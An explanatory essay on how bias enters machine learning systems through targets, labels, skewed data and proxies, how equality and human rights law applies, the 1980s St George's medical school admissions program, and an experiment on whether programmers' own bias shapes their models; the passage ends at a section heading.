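# Human rights risks from bias that AI systems inherit from their programmers and training data

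## How people's choices enter a learning system, and what equality law demands

A machine learning system is software that derives a rule from past examples instead of following one written beforehand. Its makers supply the examples and a measure of error, and the computer searches for the rule that fits best. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort applications, and police forces and welfare offices use them to choose whom to look at more closely. When the rule treats women, an ethnic minority or some other group worse without good reason, researchers call this algorithmic bias. It is a human rights matter because equal treatment is among the first rights that human rights treaties guarantee. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), named equality, privacy and the right to an effective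 remedy as the rights most at risk, and added that people often do not know that a system played any part in a decision about them.

Bias can enter an AI system in several ways, at different stages of its development, and these call for different remedies. The popular explanation that AI inherits the prejudices of its programmers does not distinguish between them. They are easiest to distinguish by following the development of one system.

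### Building a loan model

A hypothetical bank wants software to rank loan applicants by risk. Each month 800 people from the town's ethnic majority and 200 from a minority apply, and 95% of each group would repay. (All figures are invented.) The steps below roughly follow *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019).

A bank that wants a system to predict lending risk must first define "risk", and that definition becomes the target, the quantity the system is told to predict. Suppose 5% of both minority and majority borrowers never repay, but 20% of minority borrowers have paid late at least once, against 10% of the majority, because their paydays are more often irregular. If the bank chooses "never repaid" as the target, the two groups are equally risky. It might instead choose "paid late at least once", which shows up sooner and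 gives the developers more cases to work with. Minority borrowers would then look twice as risky, although they repay just as often. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a similar problem in hiring, where an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who can only afford to live far from the office.

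People's choices also enter through the training data, the past examples from which the system learns its rule. The bank has repayment records only for people to whom it lent, and its loan officers used to turn away many minority applicants, so its files cover 900 majority borrowers and 100 minority borrowers. The model learns about the minority's finances from only those 100 cases. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a representative sample would not entirely solve this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population would also make up 5% of the sample.

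Each record needs a label, the answer that the system should learn to give, such as "defaulted" or "repaid". At this bank, the label depends on the judgement of the collections staff, who decide when an account counts as a default. Of every 100 majority customers who miss three payments, they give 40 extra time and record 60 as defaults. Of every 100 minority customers who do the same, they give 10 extra time and record 90 as defaults. Minority customers are therefore labelled as defaulting 50% more often for the same conduct. More data labelled this way would not help. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the point with two imaginary colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, collects more pictures of women, and sees the gap shrink. The other has a hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, that scores women too low. He also collects more women's records, but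 nothing changes because the fault was in the ratings.

Then the developers choose features, the facts about a person that the system uses as input. Length of credit history is an obvious candidate, but young people and recent arrivals to the country have short histories.

In training, the computer fits candidate rules to the records, and the developers choose among them. Suppose the first rule predicts correctly for 855 of the 900 majority borrowers and 70 of the 100 minority borrowers, and the second for 828 and 90. Overall accuracy is 92.5% for the first and 91.8% for the second. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy picks the first, so three in ten minority borrowers get a wrong prediction, even if nobody involved thought about the minority.

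A single rule can also be inaccurate when the same fact means different things for different groups. For example, a recent house move might often follow a lost job among majority borrowers and a new job among minority borrowers. If 36 of 180 majority borrowers who had moved defaulted (20%), and one of 20 minority borrowers who had moved did (5%), a single rule would put the risk for both groups at 37 in 200, or 18.5%. That is about right for the majority but far too high for the minority. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. A separate rule for the minority may not solve the problem, because one default among 20 people is too little data for a reliable estimate.

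The finished model gives each applicant a score, and the bank must set a threshold above which it refuses the loan. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not be, here the 760 majority and 190 minority applicants who would have repaid. Suppose a strict threshold turns away 76 of these majority applicants and 57 of the minority applicants, giving false positive rates of 10% and 30%. A looser threshold turns away 38 and 19, lowering the rates to 5% and 10%, but it also approves more people who will not repay. Whatever the software does, the bank's management must decide how to weigh bad loans against wrongful refusals. People also disagree about which rates should be equal, because several reasonable measures of fairness cannot all be met at once when groups differ in their underlying rates.

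Before launch, the bank tests the model on records it kept back from training. If those records come from the same files as the training data, their labels reflect the same uneven leniency by the collections staff, and a model that copies it will score well. A test can also miss errors that affect a group with few examples in the test set. Suresh and Guttag cite two widely used collections of face photographs in which darker-skinned women accounted for 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A face analysis program could fail badly on those women with little effect on its overall score.

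Finally, people choose how to use the system. The makers may have meant the score as advice, but in practice the loan officer has four minutes per file and follows it. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, lists this shift from assisting to deciding among the typical ways in which a model ends up doing a job for which nobody designed it. The bank's decisions also feed back into the training data. The 57 minority applicants whom it wrongly refused will never produce repayment records that prove the model wrong, so next year's data will lack them.

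### Why deleting the column does not help

The natural reaction is to remove ethnicity from the data. Suppose the bank does so and keeps the postcode. This is where its applicants live:

| District | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| East | 80 | 160 |
| Rest of the town | 720 | 40 |

The harsher labelling makes the records show more defaults in East, so the model deducts points for an address there. The deduction affects 80% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants. Postcode has become a proxy, or stand-in, for minority status.

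In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), writing as an employee of the American lender Upstart, proposes a way to judge when a feature is a strong enough proxy for group membership to concern a lender. The test looks for the single value or range that reveals most about group membership, because an average such as a correlation can hide a small range that reveals a lot. It measures how much more likely minority applicants are than majority applicants to have that value. In the invented town, 80% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants live in East, so the ratio is 8. Sharma prefers this ratio to a flat rule such as "95% of the people with this value belong to the group", which is much harder to meet for small groups. The flat rule requires a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so hardly any feature would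 count as a proxy for a small minority.

A combination of features can also act as a proxy. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company discovering that 90% of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A reviewer who checked each feature separately would miss this connection.

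Real credit data can reveal a borrower's sex even when it is withheld, but they do not always show that this causes harm. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed the sex column from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained a separate model to guess it from the rest. Its best score was a modest 0.65, meaning that given a random man and woman, it would identify which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores were higher when the data included age and marital status. The results of their loan models were close to equal for men and women on all three standard fairness measures. The safer reading is that the data reveal something about sex, but nobody has shown that women lose loans as a result. Navya and colleagues instead interpret the findings as hidden discrimination that audits miss.

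Removing the proxy as well may not make a model fair. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reviews work on credit scoring in which removing a suspect variable and refitting the model did not reliably restore fairness, partly because correlated variables took its place, and sometimes made predictions much less accurate. It also describes a large British credit dataset on which machine learning improved predictions without systematically leaving protected groups worse off. The presence of proxies is therefore a reason to test a model for discrimination, but does not by itself prove that the model discriminates.

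The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, on whom Zuiderveen Borgesius draws, observed that facts properly relevant to a decision may also reveal group membership. Credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also indicates age. Sharma suggests adjusting such a feature instead of dropping it. Truncating very long credit histories makes the feature less indicative of age while keeping some of its use. Deleting the ethnicity column creates another problem, because a bank that does not know who belongs to which group cannot count how many of each it refuses. American lenders commonly estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses for this purpose. In the European Union, data protection law forbids most use of ethnic data, with exceptions, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that this makes it harder to check for bias.

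### Language models

Chatbots are built in more stages and by more people. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust it whenever it predicts wrongly. The actual next word serves as the label, so nobody has to add one. Whatever the writers of that text habitually said about nurses, immigrants or engineers affects the predictions. Developers choose which text to collect, which languages to include and what to filter out. In the second stage, they train the model on people's judgments. Staff or contractors write example answers, or compare two answers and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Developers also write instructions for the raters and for another model that grades answers. A rater's role is much like that of the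 collections clerk at the bank, and the person who writes the instructions is like the manager who chose the target.

### Three things that people call programmer bias

With the loan model in view, the popular phrase comes apart into three.

The first source of bias is the maker's own prejudice. A developer who wants to exclude the minority could deliberately use postcode as a proxy, and Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that discrimination by proxy is harder to detect than open discrimination. The second is the maker's design choices. Choosing "paid late at least once" as the target doubled the minority's apparent risk, though the person who chose it may only have wanted more examples. The third is bias that was already in the data before any programmer worked with it, such as the collections staff's uneven leniency. Strictly speaking, this is not the programmer's bias, though people often call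 it that. An inherited bias is an unequal pattern that a system takes over from its data or its makers.

Prejudice, design choices and biased labels overlap, since using the clerks' labels without checking them is also a design choice. They are still worth separating because each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. To establish prejudice, one needs to know something about a person's reasons. A design choice can be found in the project's documents and reversed. Bias in the labels appears only when somebody compares them with what customers actually did, and replacing the whole development team with kinder people would not remove it. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following Barocas and Selbst, lists five ways discrimination enters unintentionally (target, labels, data collection, features, proxies) and one way it enters on purpose. In his judgment, which is not based on a count, the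 unintentional kind is probably more common.

### Equality in the treaties

Article 7 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948, states that all are equal before the law and entitled to its equal protection without discrimination. Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty. Its Article 26 requires the law to guarantee "equal and effective protection against discrimination" (quoted in Huang, 2023, *Article 26, International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*). The grounds it lists include sex, race, skin colour, religion, language, opinion, origin, birth and property, and the words "other status" leave the list open. A protected ground is a characteristic on which the law forbids unequal treatment.

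The Covenant does not define discrimination. *General comment No. 18* (1989), an interpretation by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, supplies a definition drawn from the conventions on racial discrimination and discrimination against women. It defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, on a ground such as race or sex, that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because either purpose or effect is enough, a bank whose model has this effect falls within the definition even if the bank meant no harm.

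The comment makes two more points that apply to the loan model. First, Article 26 covers discrimination "in law or in fact" in any field that public authorities regulate, even if the Covenant doesn't mention that field, and lending is such a field. Second, a difference in treatment is not discrimination if its criteria are reasonable and objective and its aim is legitimate. Refusing loans to people who cannot repay them clearly meets this test. In November 2020, the committee that monitors the convention on racial discrimination warned the 182 member states of the risk of algorithmic bias in law enforcement, as Scoop reported in *UN Committee Issues Recommendations To Combat Racial Profiling*.

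In Europe the central text is Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a similar list of grounds that also ends in "other status". It is narrower than Article 26 in that it protects only the enjoyment of the Convention's own rights. These don't include a right to a loan, so a refused applicant would have to tie the refusal to something the Convention does cover, such as private life. The later Protocol 12 extends the prohibition to any right set forth by law, but only twenty states had ratified it by October 2020.

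### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected ground. If the bank's formula subtracts ten points for minority origin, that is direct discrimination, even if the developer only wanted to predict defaults more accurately. The definition in the EU's Racial Equality Directive does not mention motive.

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The deduction for living in East is such a rule. It applies to everyone but affects 80% of one group and 10% of the other. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Biao v. Denmark* (2016) that such a case "does not necessarily require a discriminatory intent", as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) recounts in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*.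 The harm to the applicant from East is the same whatever the developer intended, and requiring proof of intent would let discriminators escape liability by claiming good intentions.

The bank can still defend the rule under EU law by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding unpaid loans is a legitimate aim. Using the postcode is appropriate if it does predict default, though the uneven labels would cast doubt on that. Necessity is harder to show. If 50 loans in 1,000 fail when the model uses the postcode and 51 fail when it does not, the bank will struggle to explain why it needs the postcode. If the second figure is 80, the bank has an argument, unless using income and repayment record would work as well and do less harm. A court weighs all the circumstances, and Zuiderveen Borgesius considers this one of the law's weaknesses because neither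 the bank nor the customer can be sure of the outcome in advance.

Whether a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination therefore matters, because most of the EU directives allow direct discrimination only in a short, closed list of situations, while the possible justifications for indirect discrimination are not limited to such a list. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius generally classify accidental discrimination by proxy as indirect. US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, but Sharma classifies decisions made through proxies as disparate treatment, the counterpart of direct discrimination. The same postcode rule could thus face a stricter test in one legal setting than in another.

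All this assumes that somebody notices the discrimination. A person whom the bank turns down on its website sees only the refusal and may not know that a model ranked her. To make out a case of indirect discrimination, she must usually show a disproportionate effect on a group, and the bank holds the figures she would need.

### How the treaties reach a company

Human rights treaties bind states, so they would apply directly to the lender's model if a city ran the lender. They apply to a private bank indirectly, through the state's duties. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe states' duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, through legislation, investigation and redress. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private bank does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate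 steps. Someone wronged by a company can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the state gave too little protection.

The law that binds the bank is national equality law. In the EU, much of it implements four directives. These prohibit discrimination based on ethnic origin or sex in the supply of goods and services, which includes lending. They prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only at work, although national law may go further.

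The Guiding Principles give companies a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, over and above national law. Companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm that is directly linked to their products through business partners. They are expected to do this through "human rights due diligence", which means assessing the likely effects, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting them. For the loan model, this would mean counting refusals by group before launch and at intervals afterwards. The United Nations text states that it creates no new obligations in international law, so a bank that ignores it breaks no treaty. Later texts intended to be more specific to AI include the Toronto Declaration, a statement by human rights groups, and the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1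 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026) is addressed to governments. It concentrates on sex and gender, racism, and sexual orientation and gender identity, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*.

Often one company develops the scoring software and another, in this case the bank, uses it to score people. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in September 2026 that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to users, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risk. In the loan example, the developer that chose the target could leave the bank liable for that choice.

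### Unequal treatment that the law does not catch

A learning system can sort people by almost any characteristic, and most characteristics are not protected grounds. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C, presumably because such addresses were associated with more accidents in past data. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use this case and an invented electricity company to show the limits of equality law. The company demands a deposit of €1,000 from people with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years, and €100 from everybody else. It does so because 5% of the first group once left debts unpaid. If that group has the same mix of ethnicities and sexes as the whole country, no protected ground is involved. Yet 95% of its members have always paid, and they cannot see why their car should affect their deposit.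 If they are mostly poor, the deposit also makes them poorer.

The gap is clearest for poverty. Article 26 and Article 14 list "property" as a protected ground, but the EU directives, which are the rules that apply to a private bank, do not. A model that charges poor people more is therefore hard to challenge under the directives unless poverty in that town coincides with ethnicity or another listed ground, as it often does in practice. The words "other status" do not cover every characteristic either, because the European Court of Human Rights interprets them in light of the grounds listed before them, and a letter in a house number has little in common with race, religion or birth.

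## The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program that marked applicants down for their race and for their sex, both of which are central to equality law. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that the school had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places, interviewed roughly a quarter of them and made offers to about 70% of those interviewed. Most rejections therefore happened on paper, before anybody at the school had met the applicant.

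Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to take over the work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that treating every form the same way would make selection fairer. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote a description of his method from the official investigation, the Commission for Racial Equality's *Medical school admissions* (1988). Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years, included every criterion they treated as relevant, and adjusted the program to match. In 1979 both the program and the selectors graded that year's applicants, and their grades matched at a level of 90–95%. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

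The national application form had no question about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth and sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average. IEEE Spectrum says these points were deducted, but Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who saw the program running, remembers that higher scores were worse. Collier wrote more than thirty years later that the same application scored 19 with the entries "male" and "Caucasian" and 37 with "female" and "non-Caucasian". The applicant would have been interviewed with the first score and rejected with the second. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties, so the accounts agree on the size of the penalties whichever way the scale ran.

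### How the bias came to light

Several people at St George's knew about the weightings before any outsider did. A senior committee reviewed the program and, in Collier's words, "saw nothing wrong". IEEE Spectrum, however, reports that an internal review noticed the rules on name and birthplace, and that Franglen reassured its members that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained that the program discriminated. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it.

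Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, both senior lecturers at St George's, had just published a study of students at 11 London medical schools. According to Gulliver (2019), *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, they went through the names of students who sat their finals in 1982, 1983 and 1984, checked photographs where they could, and counted doubtful cases as European. Collier had also written four letters to the dean asking how St George's chose its own students. The dean told Collier in a corridor that he would not understand the program.

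In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door while Evans was entering applications, and asked Evans to change the two entries. Franglen then walked in. Collier told him that the program was illegal, and Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." The next day Burke and Collier wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act 1976. Colleagues ostracised Collier and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. He received one years later, along with a public apology, but Burke never became a professor.

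### What the Commission found

The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record. It was no defence that the program copied existing practice. Up to 60 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview. Lowry and Macpherson say this was because of their sex or racial origin, whereas *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) counts all 60 as non-Caucasian and applies the figure to a single year. Either way, the number is large compared with the roughly 500 interviews the school held each year.

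The consequences for the school were mild. The Commission could have served a non-discrimination notice, which is a formal order under the Act, but decided against it. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have wronged, and offered places to three of them. If the estimate of 60 a year held for the four years in which the program did all the screening, as many as 240 people were denied an interview because of its bias, and they could not have known this from their rejection letters.

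The Commission advised other medical schools that everyone who uses a program to help select students should find out what it contains. Staff should be trained to recognise discrimination, and no single person should have sole charge of any stage. The Commission also asked for a question on racial origin on the national form.

### Whether the program added any bias

Lowry and Macpherson concluded from the 90–95% match that the program was "not introducing new bias" and only reproduced what the selectors were already doing, a conclusion later writers have often repeated. This is a convincing account of where the racial bias came from. Franglen was fitting the program to his colleagues' decisions (and his own, since he was an assessor), and selectors elsewhere showed a similar pattern without any program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues,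 1995) reports that among people who applied in 1986 to St Mary's, another London medical school, the odds of acceptance were 2.7 times higher for white applicants than for minority applicants with equivalent qualifications. If a white applicant had an even chance, a minority applicant with the same record had about a 27% chance.

The penalty for women is harder to explain in this way. McManus and colleagues studied applicants to St Mary's in 1981 and 1986 and found no evidence of discrimination against women. The selectors at St George's may have been unusual in this respect, or the program may have matched their decisions poorly.

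The 90–95% match between the program and the selectors also does not show that the program did no more harm than they did. Lowry and Macpherson call the figure a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum calls it the share of cases in which program and panel agreed, which is a different measure. On the second reading, they disagreed about 5–10% of applicants, or 100 to 200 people out of 2,000, which could easily include 60 extra rejections of minority applicants. High agreement is also easier to reach when most applicants are rejected. The selectors turned down three quarters of applicants on paper, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with them 75% of the time. A better test would have used the double grading of 1979 to count, for each group, the applicants whom only the panel would have interviewed and those whom only the program would have.

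Making assessments consistent, as Franglen wanted, could itself have changed who got through. In an invented example, four assessors share the forms equally. Three ignore race, and the fourth takes 60 points from every minority applicant, so the average penalty is 15. Among 100 minority applicants who would clear the bar by 10 points without a penalty, the fourth assessor rejects 25 and the others pass 75. A program that applies the average penalty takes 15 points from each of them and rejects all 100. If they would clear the bar by 20 points, the assessors still reject 25 but the program rejects none, so consistency can raise or lower the number of rejections. But applicants lost any chance they had of getting a fair-minded assessor.

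A fixed rule also stays the same when people's judgments change. By 1991 the odds ratio that McManus and colleagues measured had fallen from 2.7 to 1.46, which raises the 27% chance in the earlier example to about 41%. A program tuned to the selectors of 1979 would have kept applying the old penalty until somebody edited it. If Franglen's remark to Collier is accurate, somebody apparently did edit the St George's program at some point.

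The Commission criticised the staff because many had no idea what the program contained, while those who did know failed to report the bias. Many treated the program as beyond question. Psychologists call this general tendency automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that people follow a computer's advice because it seems rational, and sometimes because following it reduces their own responsibility. At St George's, people took very little responsibility for the program. Younge reports that the school later said it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. That is hard to reconcile with Evans's complaint and with Franglen's reassurance to the committee.

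Yet the program also made the discrimination provable. Collier changed two entries in an application, kept the rest the same, and saw the score change. This test would not work on a human assessor, who would remember the form from the first reading and could always give another reason for a rejection. IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into code. Comparison with later research supports this. To show discrimination by human selectors, McManus and colleagues needed the records of thousands of applicants and a statistical model that adjusted for exam grades, date of application and other differences.

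### From hand-set weights to learned ones

Franglen chose the program's weights himself, including the negative ones for women and non-Caucasians, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and Gerards make clear in an article. The program was therefore not machine learning, though writers on AI often describe it as if it had learned from data. Zuiderveen Borgesius's earlier study for the Council of Europe calls the old admission files the program's training data, and Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent scholarship, refers to an algorithm that the hospital "trained".

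The simplification does little harm to the main point, because Franglen did by hand what a training procedure does automatically. He compared the program's grades with the selectors', changed a weight, and compared again. If a computer were trained on the same files, labelled "interviewed" or "rejected", it would look for the weights that produced the fewest disagreements with those labels. If the selectors had turned away minority applicants whose grades would have got a white applicant an interview, a rule based on grades alone would wrongly predict interviews for them. A penalty for a non-European surname would remove some of those errors, so the computer would adopt one. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* makes the general point that flawed data can let an algorithm inherit "the prejudices of prior decision makers" (Barocas and Selbst, 2016). The statistician Thomas Lumley made the same comparison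 when Amazon's abandoned recruiting model was in the news, remarking that people were repeating the mistake 30 years on (Lumley, 2018).

The penalty can be harder to find in a learned model than it was at St George's, where the program attached a number to a category and the finding of direct discrimination followed naturally. A learned model may have no field for race and still reproduce the selectors' preferences through proxies such as birthplace and school. Jotwell's reviewer finds the phrase about "no new bias" alarming for this reason. Copying preferences through proxies could count as indirect discrimination, which a school may try to justify.

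The racial bias was already in the selectors' past decisions before Franglen wrote the program. But his choice to have the program predict those decisions mattered more than any single weight in it. He could instead have had it predict how well students did once they were at the school. That would have brought its own problems, since the school had no results for people it had rejected, but it would not have counted imitating prejudice as success. The program would have treated applicants the same way whether or not Franglen shared the selectors' prejudice.

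### A good intake and a biased filter

St George's looked better than some of its neighbours on the usual measure. Burke and Collier's study found that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 6% at Guy's and St Thomas's and 14% at the Royal Free, which had the highest figure. Lowry and Macpherson give 5% for Westminster. They found the comparison more worrying than reassuring because it raised the question of what was happening at the other schools.

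Timing partly explains the figure of 12%. A British medical course takes about five years, so students who sat their finals between 1982 and 1984 had mostly entered before the program took over. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the program's effect. Younge, however, reports that black and Asian students seemed well represented in every year of the school, partly because many had come in through clearing, the process in which universities fill leftover places once applicants have their actual exam grades. Clearing accounted for 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of the Caucasian ones.

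In an intake of 150 that was 12% non-Caucasian, 18 students would be non-Caucasian. At those rates, about 7 of the 18 and 15 of the other 132 would have entered through clearing. Minority students would then make up about a third of the clearing entrants but only 9% of those who came by the ordinary route. The final total does not show this difference because it combines the two groups. It also leaves out everyone who went elsewhere or gave up medicine.

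Comparing the intake with the general population can mislead too, because groups apply at different rates. In 1991 people of Asian background were 4.7% of the British population and 18.2% of entrants to medical schools, but 23.6% of applicants. The gap between applicants and entrants is not enough to establish discrimination, because the groups also differed in their grades and in how early they applied. McManus and colleagues adjusted for such differences and found that minority applicants still fared worse.

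None of this is possible without a record of applicants' ethnicity. In 1988 nobody knew what share of medical applicants came from ethnic minorities, and Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them on the application form. The Commission only recommended a question on race, although IEEE Spectrum writes that it "mandated" one. The government opened talks with the admissions bodies, and the central admissions office began collecting the data in the autumn of 1989.

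McManus and colleagues used the new records to examine 5,553 British applicants for entry in 1991 and found that a non-European surname predicted rejection better than ethnic origin did. Once they took surname into account, being non-white made no further difference. Selectors were most likely inferring ethnicity from the name, much as St George's had done for its program. The disadvantage was statistically significant at 12 of the 28 medical schools, and 15 of the other 16 showed a disadvantage that was not statistically significant.

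They proposed hiding names from selectors until the interview stage. McManus and Richards (1995) also put this proposal to a wider university readership in *Skewed selection needs rethink*. Hiding names does not conflict with recording ethnicity, because the central office can keep the data for checking results while selectors see only a code number.

Some researchers would go further and let the selection model use race, the kind of information St George's had used to keep black applicants out. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a simulation of college admissions based on a national sample of American teenagers. Test scores and other school results related differently to college success for black and white students, so a model that ignored race misranked black applicants. A model that used race could admit substantially more of them without lowering the average grades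 of those admitted.

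## Do programmers pass on their own prejudices? Tests on engineers and on language models

We can't know whether a different vice-dean at St George's would have written a fairer program, but an experiment can come close to testing this by giving many programmers the same job and comparing what they write. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this with about 400 machine learning engineers to find out how much of a program's bias comes from the programmer and how much from the data.

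### One assignment for 400 engineers

About 80% of the engineers were on a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university. They had worked for 1.2 years on average, and 31% had been software engineers at a household-name company. The others were freelancers from an online platform, with nearly four years' experience on average. Each engineer had to write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application, and run it on 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Together the programs produced 8.2 million predictions.

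The scores came from an OECD survey that tests adults' numeracy in many countries, so the researchers had a test result for every person whose score the engineers tried to predict. Researchers who study hiring usually have to rely on managers' ratings of the people who were hired.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data that fairly represented the people in the survey. The other three received skewed data, in which the selection of people portrayed women less favorably. Of these three, one got no further help, another got a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last got the reminder and a plainly written paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. In the trial's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed set a "dataset of convenience" whose members fit the stereotype about who is good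 at mathematics.

Rewards varied too. The students' grades depended on the accuracy of their predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned one of two pass marks and one of two levels of extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. In every condition the researchers measured accuracy on a representative group, so an engineer with skewed data stood to gain by noticing and correcting the skew.

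Finally, the researchers ran the test that Collier had improvised at St George's. They gave each program pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex, and compared its predictions for the two candidates in each pair.

### How a skewed sample skews a prediction

In a hypothetical population of 100 men and 100 women, half of each group scores 300 on a mathematics test and half scores 200, so men and women both average 250. The only available scores come from a company that employs men in all kinds of jobs but women mainly in clerical work that needs no mathematics. Its files cover all 100 men, the 50 women who score 200, and only 10 of the 50 women who score 300.

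The 60 women in the files have a total of 13,000 points, an average of about 217. A program that fits these records as closely as it can will deduct about 33 points for being a woman, and changing the sex on an application would reveal the deduction. The gap exists because high-scoring women are missing from the files. Every score in the files is correct, and no clerk marked anyone unfairly. Ten times as many records from the same company would produce the same deduction.

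An engineer who knew that the files included only one in five of the high-scoring women could count each of those 10 women five times. The women's average would then be 250 again, and the penalty would disappear. The paper for the engineers drew on this kind of weighting, among other techniques. But nobody can work out the one-in-five figure from the files alone.

### What made the engineers' programs better or worse

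Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias came from the skewed data. Their four-page conference summary refers readers to a longer manuscript for most of the estimates, but it reports that about a third of the benefit of sound data came from the engineers' own behaviour. Engineers with sound data worked more hours, because each hour was more worthwhile, and responded more strongly to the rewards.

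This finding makes it harder to separate the programmer's influence from that of the data. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, reports a talk on the study and concludes that biased data and "biased programmers" both affected the outcome, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. But an engineer who gives up early on a poor dataset is not prejudiced in any ordinary sense.

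The engineers' characteristics also did not predict how biased their programs were. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test that measures how readily a person links men with careers and women with family. Engineers with low scores for this bias wrote code that was no less biased than the rest.

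The experiment found no evidence of a difference, but it could easily have missed a small one. Women were 29% of the engineers, or about 116 people, which is roughly 29 in each condition if they were evenly spread. Black and Latino engineers made up only about 5%, or about five people in each condition, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about them.

Groups did differ in the pattern of their mistakes. When one man's program misjudged a candidate, another man's was more likely to be wrong in the same direction. This matters for averaging because two errors cancel only if they are in opposite directions. If two programs are each typically out by 10 points, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the average of their predictions is typically out by 10 × √((1 + *r*)/2). That is 7.1 points if the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but 8.9 if *r* is 0.6. The researchers found that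 averaging predictions from men's and women's programs improved the result, because the predictions were equally good and their errors were uncorrelated.

VentureBeat first reported the study under a headline that called white men the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected the headline and text because they misinterpreted the study. Individually, the engineers were about equally biased. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the programs share. If a man's program and a woman's program both score women 33 points too low, the average of the two will also be 33 points too low.

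The reminder improved accuracy, mostly by reducing variance (the scatter of the predictions) and much less by reducing bias (a lean in one direction). For example, if a woman's true score is 250, four engineers' programs might predict 190, 210, 230 and 250, an average of 220. Four engineers who have read the reminder might work more carefully and write programs that predict 210, 215, 225 and 230. The average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, falls from 1,400 to about 960. But the average prediction is still 220, which is 30 points too low, so the bias against her has not changed.

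Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias in their programs, but most did not follow the advice, and that group's programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. A company might do better to have a few specialists apply the correction to the data before anyone else uses it, rather than give the method to every engineer.

### Where a programmer's outlook has room to matter

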